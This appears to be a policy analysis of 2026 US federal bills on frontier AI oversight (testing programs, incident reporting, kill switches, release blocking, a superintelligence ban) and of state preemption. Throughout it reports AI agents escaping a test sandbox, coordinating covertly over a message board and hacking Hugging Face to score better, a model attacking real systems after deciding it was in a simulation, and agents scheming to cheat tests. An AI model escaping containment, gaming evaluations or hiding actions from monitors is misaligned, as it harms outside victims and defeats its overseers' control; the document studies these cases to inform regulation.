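Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since then.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies regardless of a company's revenue or spending. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above that threshold, including a company that is only starting to train one. A start-up that downloaded a very large open-weight model and substantially modified it would have the same duties as OpenAI.

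Developers' main duty would be to take part in a testing program that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up. They would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the department needed them and asked. Nobody could sell a model or release it for download without taking part.

The department would send the developer a report on the risks it had found, and the developer could then release the model anyway. But a developer that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act.

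The bill's sponsors describe the results as data for a future law. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that requiring information under threat of a penalty was already "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow. The expiry date is a reasonable safeguard against that growth, and a voluntary program would yield the least information about the companies with the most to hide.

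Hawley and Blumenthal define loss of control very broadly. Their definition includes an AI system that subverts its shutdown mechanism or pursues goals its operators did not intend, but also any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that ignores its instructions and gives a customer the wrong refund policy would qualify. Such a broad definition does little harm in a program that only collects data, because nobody pays a fine when a model misbehaves in a test. But if a law made companies report every loss of control, the same definition would overwhelm officials with reports of trivial errors.

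The bill also covers *scheming*, which it defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The bill sensibly counts failed attempts too, since testers would much rather find a model that tries to disable its monitoring than one that has already disabled it.

### Warner's AI Safety Board bill

Warner began with a milder bill, introduced on July 21. It would have required developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers would have decided whether to make any changes in response to the NSA's findings, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that incident reporting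 would also have been voluntary.

By late September Warner had a new bill that went much further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that it would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

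Roll Call's account gives neither a threshold for coverage nor a penalty. Warner's July bill defined a frontier model by what it can do. It covers any model that performs very well, or that someone could modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition follows the danger more closely than a threshold based on computing power would, but it is harder to apply early. A company knows before training how much computing power it will use, while it may have to test the finished model to learn what the model can do. A law could cover every model above a computing threshold and let officials add smaller ones that turn out to be dangerous.

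Warner told the Senate on September 29 that he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Ted Cruz blocked the bill, partly because he thought it gave the board too much authority.

### The deadlines in practice

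Suppose a developer plans to release a model on November 1. Under Warner's bill, it would have to give the board access by September 17. If it waited until October 1, it could not release the model before November 15.

Now suppose that another of the developer's models breaks out of a test on October 1, and that the developer notices the same day. It would have to tell the board by October 31, or by October 4 if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The other two bills would produce different dates:

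| | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on November 1 | Board has access by September 17 | Developer publishes a report by November 1 | Developer is in the testing program before November 1 |
| Incident on October 1 | Report by October 31 | Report by October 4, if it is a critical safety incident | No deadline, but the Energy Department can ask for information |
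| Incident on October 1 with an imminent threat | Report by October 4, for a threat to national security | Report to law enforcement by October 2, for a threat of death or serious injury | No deadline |

Developers do not always notice an incident on the day it happens. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were responsible. A 72-hour deadline counted from the attack would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so OpenAI's deadline would have been July 23. This is fairer, but it favors companies that monitor their models badly, because they do not have to report incidents they never discover.

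Thirty days gives a company time to investigate, and early accounts are often wrong, as OpenAI's was. But officials might need to warn other potential victims much sooner. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting developers amend a report after filing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the sponsors' June draft had allowed 15 days.

### What disclosure would reveal

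Outsiders could learn from a published framework what a company had promised. Researchers could compare different companies' promises, and an auditor could show that a company had broken its own. Outsiders would learn much less from the framework about how dangerous a particular model was.

This was the main complaint of ARI and the other groups that wrote to senators on September 16. They warned that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that companies had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this complaint, because the government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and a verifier would judge whether the largest developers' plans were adequate. Although the bill penalizes a developer for refusing the verifier access or failing to respond to its report, it mostly leaves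 later regulations to determine when the developer must fix the problems the verifier finds.

The developer would also hire the verifier, so a strict verifier might lose business. Obernolte and Trahan included safeguards against this. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from, and they could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. This protection may persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

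Developers have a legitimate worry about trade secrets, so the bill lets them black out parts of what they publish if they give a reason and send the Commerce Department the full version. Officials would see much more than the public, and outside researchers would have to trust those officials to object when a company hid too much.

Incident reports could reveal more than frameworks, but only if the law makes clear what counts as an incident. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

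- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the second requires any harm, so the bill would cover many near misses. But it does not define loss of control, which could have led to a dispute over the July attack. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control, because it was able to shut its agents down. Officials could have replied that for eleven days OpenAI did not know it needed to shut them down. A company's lawyers should not have to settle that question in 72 hours. Congress could have settled it by adding a sentence to cover any model that gets outside the limits its developer has set.

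DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act's official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists no such section. The bill would let anyone, including an employee, report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but an employee whose employer guessed who had reported it would have to look to other laws for protection.

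### Whether tests can detect loss of control

Testers can usually find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as hack into a server, by asking it to try. Finding out whether it would do so against orders is much harder, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) describes agents "scheming on how to cheat tests." OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face for a similar purpose.

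Bad behavior in a test can also be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real companies' systems after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. It might have stopped if it had been sure the companies were real, or it might have justified the attack in another way.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has some defenses against cheating, though they would work better against cheating by developers than by models. It calls for classified tests, which a developer could not train its models to pass, and for skilled teams that attack a model as a determined criminal would. It also calls for "blind" evaluations but does not define them.

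Testing is also difficult because dangerous behavior may emerge only when many agents work together. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, after sharing notes on a message board for weeks. Testers who examined one copy of the same model for 45 days might not have seen this behavior. To reproduce those conditions, a government board would need enough computing power to run hundreds of agents for weeks. It would also need a test environment sealed much better than OpenAI's, because the attack began in a test.

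Tests are still useful. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 taking unauthorized actions online, the kind of behavior the bills were meant to find. A developer has good reason to hold back a model that misbehaves in a test, but good behavior is only weak evidence that a model is safe. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill attaches no consequence to a bad result, though Warner's board could have written one into its standards.

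### Models used only inside a company

Warner's 45-day rule and the Hawley–Blumenthal ban on deployment would apply only when a company lets outsiders use its model, so neither would cover a model that stayed inside the company, like the research model in the July attack.

The bills reach such models in other ways. The Energy Department could ask for information about a system that its developer never planned to sell, because the duty to take part does not depend on deployment. Warner's board would hear about incidents and could perhaps set standards for internal use. The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three on releases but has the most detailed rules on internal models. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the verifiers' assessments would also cover internal models.

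Three months is a long time in AI development. OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' notes in late May, so a summary at the end of June could have mentioned them, but only if the people writing it had heard about them. A duty to report to the government at least gives someone in the company a reason to ask staff what they have noticed.

The companies could object that inspecting every internal model would slow their research. This is a serious objection to a mandatory wait before each internal use, but a weak one to a quarterly summary. Inspectors could also examine a model while the company kept using it, although they might then discover a danger only after it had done some damage.

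### Who would do the work

All three bills would need government staff who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay such people very well. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft addressed this by authorizing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and letting it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists neither provision. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News noted.

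The Institute for Security and Technology described this danger when it reviewed a different proposal, under which CAISI would test models before release but developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute wrote that such a check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A 45-day period raises the same concern. If several companies submitted models in the same month and the board had only one qualified team, some of those models would reach the public after a very brief examination.

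Obernolte and Trahan's solution was to move most of the work to private verifiers, who can pay market salaries and charge the developers. Officials would still have to license the verifiers, review every incident report from a developer, and know enough to recognize a poor assessment.

They would also need some independence from the White House. In November, after the election, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a Commerce Department center for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Warner's board and the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would be in the same department. A president who considered the warnings a hoax could press them to go easy on a company, or to be harder on one he disliked. Published standards would make either kind of favoritism easier to spot, because outsiders could compare decisions with the standards.

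Even a well-staffed office would have needed time to put the FRONTIER Act into effect. If the act had become law on October 1, 2026, the Commerce Department would have had until March 30, 2027, to set up incident reporting and write the main regulations. Companies would not have had to publish their frameworks until October 1, 2027. The largest developers would have had a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first one. If the department had used all the time allowed for the licensing rules, that duty would have begun in the spring of 2028 at the earliest. For most of the period covered by Dario Amodei's forecast, March to September 2027, developers would have had to report incidents and publish a report on each new model, but not yet publish frameworks or hire verifiers.

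## Powers to stop a model or halt development

The disclosure and testing bills would have given officials much more information about dangerous models but little explicit power to stop one. Other members of Congress wanted the government to have that power. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting it order a shutdown after something went wrong. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were discussing a way to block the release of unsafe models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence permanently and to halt the development of advanced AI until the government had rules for it.

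### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on July 23. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the going price of cloud computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

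The amount of computing needed to reach the $100 million threshold would change with prices. If the price of computing halved, a model that had taken $150 million worth would count as a $75 million model and fall outside the bill, though it would be no less dangerous. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting computing operations. Lieu and Moran would instead have the homeland security secretary update the definitions every year.

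Each company would have to keep the ability to stop its model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut the system down completely. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. For example, if a model began breaking into other companies' servers, its developer could cut off its internet access while hospitals kept using it to write up patients' notes.

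A company would have 15 days to report a *covered incident* after becoming aware of it. Any of four events would qualify:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
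- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The secretary could order the company to act after determining that such an incident had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and the records of what the model had done.

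Ted Lieu's office described this as a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower. Testers might find, for example, that a model will help any user design a dangerous virus. If the model is obeying its users and hiding nothing, and nobody has died, then none of the four events listed in the bill has happened, and the secretary would probably have no power to act. The bill works better against a model that resists control, because three of the four events require no damage.

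A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is more than the daily revenue of any company earning less than $7.3 billion a year from its models. A company earning $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which would probably deter such a company more.

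An off switch also works only on computers that the developer controls. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own systems. It could not have shut down a copy running on somebody else's server, such as a downloaded open-weight model. The bill does little about such copies beyond telling the secretary to consider how companies make their weights available.

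### The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill

A power to block a model before its release would cover the virus example. Senate negotiators were discussing one in September but had not published a text. Most of what the public knew about it came from people who spoke anonymously to Courtney Rozen, a Reuters reporter. The terms below come from two of her articles, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (September 11, 2026) and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 14, 2026).

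| Term | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Developers would owe a duty of care | Two unnamed Senate aides |
| They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" | One unnamed Senate aide |
| The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products | An unnamed Senate aide and an unnamed lobbyist |
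| The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe | An unnamed Senate aide and another unnamed source |
| Developers would have to work with government experts to verify and test models | Klobuchar, on the record |
| The bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" | Cruz, on the record |

The two terms stated on the record are the least specific. Klobuchar did not say what would happen to a model that failed a test, and neither senator publicly described a power to block one. Rozen's sources also stressed that everything was still under negotiation. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft, so a text existed, but the public could not see it.

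Unlike a list of required precautions, a duty of care does not require Congress to predict which precautions will matter. If researchers find a better way to contain AI agents, a company that ignores it may be failing in its duty even though no statute mentions the method. But a company cannot be sure in advance what the duty requires, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Courts often judge a company's care partly by what others in its industry do. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and if all of them are racing, their usual precautions may be poor.

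The commerce secretary's reported right to demand proof could matter more than the duty itself. It would let the secretary require a company to show, before anyone was hurt, that it had been careful, whereas the victim in a negligence suit has to prove that the company was careless.

Cruz's description of the bill mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, although the warnings that had alarmed Congress that week were about losing control of AI. He may have been using shorthand in a post on X, and Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". But if the final text had followed Cruz's wording, Congress could have passed the bill without addressing what Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei had warned about.

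Everett and Gold reported that by September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays an account from unnamed sources of Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that the senators came close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to have to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". An *injunction* is an order to do something or to stop doing it. If the sources were right, Anthropic was resisting one of the bill's means of imposing a slowdown, although it had called for a slowdown more loudly than any other company.

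### The Sanders–Casar proposal

Sanders and Casar wanted to stop dangerous systems before anyone built them. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

Sanders apparently did not introduce the bill that day, although MeriTalk reported that he did. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming legislation", and a week later Gold reported that Sanders was still planning to introduce it. So when the House returned on September 14, members were probably discussing an announcement and a summary, with no bill before any committee.

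Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines an AI system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. A system would also qualify if it matched or exceeded human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

The second definition is much broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", because a model would only have to match people. A model as good as a competent person at programming, translation, bookkeeping and legal research would arguably match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some models on sale in September 2026 might already have done so. The definition matters because the proposal would create a federal agency whose jobs include supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence".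 Sanders may not have meant to outlaw products that people were already using at work, but a company's lawyers would have to take seriously the possibility that the proposal would do so.

The definition based on disempowerment is closer to what people fear, but officials would struggle to apply it. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as hacking, persuading people and making money. Experts would disagree about how much of each is enough.

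The pause would last until the new agency was "up and running" and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so it has no fixed end date. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security about 14 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mostly by combining existing agencies. An AI agency would have to start with far fewer people who knew the subject. A president could also prolong the pause by staffing the agency slowly, or shorten it by appointing a head who would approve weak rules within weeks.

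The penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. A person who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary does not define the line between advanced AI and ordinary AI. The comparison makes sense if superintelligence could kill everyone, but much less sense for an engineer who trains a model slightly too long because that line is unclear.

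The proposal does have one large advantage over every other bill, which is that a ban on building a system does not depend on anyone catching it misbehaving. An off switch or a power to block a release is useful only if someone recognizes the danger in time, and OpenAI had just gone weeks without noticing what its agents were doing. Sanders and Casar also tried to address foreign developers by making international agreements and export controls against superintelligence a goal of US policy. But the American pause would not wait for those agreements, so it would still risk letting Chinese companies catch up.

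Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had a plan between these proposals. According to Gold, he wanted government certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new agency to oversee them. As with new medicines, companies could continue developing a model but couldn't put it on the market until the government approved it.

### Existing powers and their misuse

Donald Trump said on September 14 that existing law gave the government adequate tools to regulate technology companies, Rozen reported. His administration had shown this to be partly true in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of *export controls*, the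 laws on sending sensitive technology abroad.

The order was effective but hard to defend. *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, called it "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious" and noted that it kept Americans from using an American model at home. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both usually skeptical of AI regulation, argued that "arbitrary, unexplained" orders would make companies hold back new models (reproduced in R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). The Cato Institute (2026) concluded that Congress should pass a law requiring officials to follow a known procedure.

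In a dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans, according to the digital rights group EFF. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked these measures, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. By late August the court had ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for its speech, Techdirt reported.

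In September, anyone designing a power to stop models therefore had a recent example of officials punishing an AI company for disagreeing with them, and of a court blocking the punishment. The temporary order protected Anthropic for about five months until the final ruling.

### An agency or a court

The Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown before a court reviewed the decision. A company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days after it was issued.

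On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other official or agency could suspend a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge in Washington would make the decision.

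Anthropic's draft uses the thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion to determine when the government may step in, while the FRONTIER Act uses them to determine which dangers a company has to plan for. The draft's test is much stricter because the danger must be "imminent." Amodei had warned in September of a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars within 6 to 12 months. If the Commerce Department had cited his essay in court the next day, Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that a danger six months away is not imminent.

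The Senate negotiators were considering something in between. In the version Rozen described, the government could block a release and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz, one of the negotiators, later blocked Mark Warner's bill, partly because he thought it gave a board too much authority. He seems to have found a government power to stop models easier to accept if judges could review its use.

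The model stays off during the dispute if the company has to go to court, and stays on if the government does. If an agency mistakenly shut down a safe model that earns $10 million a day, a three-week case would cost the company $210 million and leave its customers without a tool they rely on. If a model that was breaking into hospitals stayed on for those three weeks, people could die. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster than that, but only if someone brings them convincing evidence.

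Whether it is worse to stop a safe model or to leave a dangerous one running depends on the situation. Before a model's release, wrongly blocking it mostly just delays the developer, so there is a good case for letting an agency hold the model back while a court reviews the decision. Once a million businesses depend on a model, shutting it off by mistake does much more damage. Even then, an official should not have to wait for a hearing to shut off a model that is attacking people. Congress could have allowed an emergency order that lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge confirmed it.

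Anthropic's draft bill would have the court decide everything "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Courts usually give some weight to an agency's findings on technical questions that experts disagree about, such as whether a model would evade its developer's monitoring. Judges are generalists, and under the draft a judge with no background in AI would have to weigh the government's experts against those of the developer, which would know its own model best.

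Homeland Security is not an ideal judge either. Its cybersecurity agency, which would run the Kill Switch Act's program, knows far more about protecting networks than about testing AI models. Developers often showed new models to government agencies before release, but no law required it, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The secretary might therefore have to order the shutdown of a model that nobody in the department had examined.

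Courts offer the better protection against abuse. Hegseth lost because a judge could ask for his reasons and found retaliation. Hashim traced Anthropic's draft to this history, calling the company the target of "a capricious executive branch". Anthropic understandably wants officials to have to prove their case to a judge.

Court review can prevent the government from overusing these powers, but it cannot make the government use them, since a judge cannot rule on a petition that nobody files. Trump had called the warnings a hoax. Under Anthropic's draft, his commerce secretary could have declined to go to court, just as his homeland security secretary could have declined to issue an order under the Kill Switch Act. Evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the published accounts of the draft include no requirement that the department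 respond.

Congress could reduce this danger by letting more people start a case. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft would have required outside auditors to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general, DLA Piper noted, and allowed them to refer violations to state attorneys general. Florida had already asked a court, under existing law, to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, was meant to keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, Hashim reported. It might therefore have ended cases like Florida's.

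This was why some safety advocates thought the draft was worse than no bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it alone. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, though a judge deciding whether a model might imminently kill 50 people would almost certainly consider those deaths anyway.

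Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. It suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints, but did not promise to lower the threshold for blocking a model.

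### The July attack under each proposal

These proposals might not have stopped the attack even if all of them had been law, with their regulations finished, by the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other. OpenAI did not realize that its agents were behind the attack until July 20, and by then it was shutting them down.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack that its sponsors cited when they introduced it. Under the Act, an event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped, and they broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test.

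The bill's text was drafted on July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, which probably explains the gap. The exclusion is sensible because testers often try to make a model resist a shutdown or deceive them, and companies might test less if every success were a reportable incident. Lieu and Moran seem not to have expected a test to have real-world effects.

Homeland Security could have argued that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment" and another company's servers are not one. OpenAI could have replied that its exercise was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. If Homeland Security had won, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report. The bill could have settled the matter with a sentence ending the exclusion once a system affects computers outside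 the test.

Even with a clear power to order a shutdown, the secretary would have acted too late. Between July 16 and July 20, the government could have learned that AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, but nobody yet knew whose agents they were, so the secretary would not have known which company to send an order to. Afterwards, an order could still have helped by making OpenAI keep the research model's weights and records for investigators.

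A power to block releases would also have been of little use against the attack, because OpenAI had not released the research model. The duty of care in the reported Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz terms would have been more relevant. If government auditors had visited in June, they might have asked why agents in a supposedly isolated test could write to a shared system. But a bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would not have given them a reason to visit.

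Anthropic's draft would almost certainly not have let the government block anything. A model had escaped its developer's control, which is one of the dangers the draft lists, but the damage was far less than $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that another, far worse attack was imminent.

The Sanders–Casar pause is the only proposal that might have prevented the attack entirely, by stopping OpenAI from training the research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if OpenAI had finished training it before the pause began, the pause might still have allowed the company to test it.

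The disclosure and testing bills would have applied more plainly, but mainly after the event. The dates in the table count from July 20.

| Proposal | Would it have applied? | Duty or power, and when | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Report to the Commerce Department by July 23 | Whether OpenAI had "lost control" of a model it could still shut down |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably | Energy Department could ask for code, data and weights at any time | Whether the department would have known to ask |
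| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Probably | Report to the board by August 19, or by July 23 if there was an imminent threat to national security | Which models it covers, and when the clock starts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | Report to Homeland Security by August 4, with a shutdown order possible from July 20 | Whether an escape from a test still counts as testing |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill, as reported | Doubtful | Proof of reasonable precautions whenever the commerce secretary asked | Almost everything, including whether loss of control is covered |
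| Anthropic's draft | Probably not, as to blocking | Court order only if a far larger disaster was imminent | How soon a court would have to rule |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Probably | Ban on developing the research model, before the attack | What counts as "advanced AI", and whether testing a finished model could continue |

OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, earlier than any of these deadlines would have required. A reporting rule would have helped less with that first notice than with the details, which officials could have demanded before OpenAI published them on August 26. The hacked German website is a stronger case for a deadline, because OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks.

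The best chance to stop the attack came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' notes. The message board had not yet caused any known harm outside the company, so a judge would have had little reason to intervene. An inspector with access to the company's internal tests could have asked the team to find out what the notes were for. Sanders and Casar's agency would have had such a role, since it would monitor frontier systems at every stage of development. Congress could give inspectors that access without imposing any pause.

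## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

All of these federal proposals overlapped with state laws. In September 2026, California had a frontier AI law in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws whose requirements would begin in January 2027. Members of Congress who agreed on what a federal law should require could still disagree about whether it should replace the state laws. Some would not vote for new federal rules unless the bill stopped states from writing their own. Others saw the state laws as the country's only binding rules and would not give them up for a federal law that might be weaker.

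### Two failed attempts in 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). It included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

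Republicans were passing the bill by budget reconciliation, which excludes most regulation. Ted Cruz got around the exclusion by making the ban a condition of extra federal broadband money, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states opposed his version.

Marsha Blackburn, an early Republican opponent of the ban, then agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety. She dropped the deal less than 24 hours later, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, pointing out that the states had legislated on it.

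On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after his deal collapsed and a year later was negotiating a bill that would override state laws. Still, almost no senators were willing to vote publicly for a ban that gave the public nothing in return.

Later that year, supporters tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but Congress again left it out (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors a federal override, noted that lawsuits are a weak approach because each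 can challenge only one law at a time and the plaintiff has to prove that law unconstitutional. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

### What the state laws required

The three states' laws are very similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes developers' main duties as assessing a model's dangers, taking precautions and publishing a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the dates and audit rule for Illinois, and Tech Jack Solutions gives the New York deadline.

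| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
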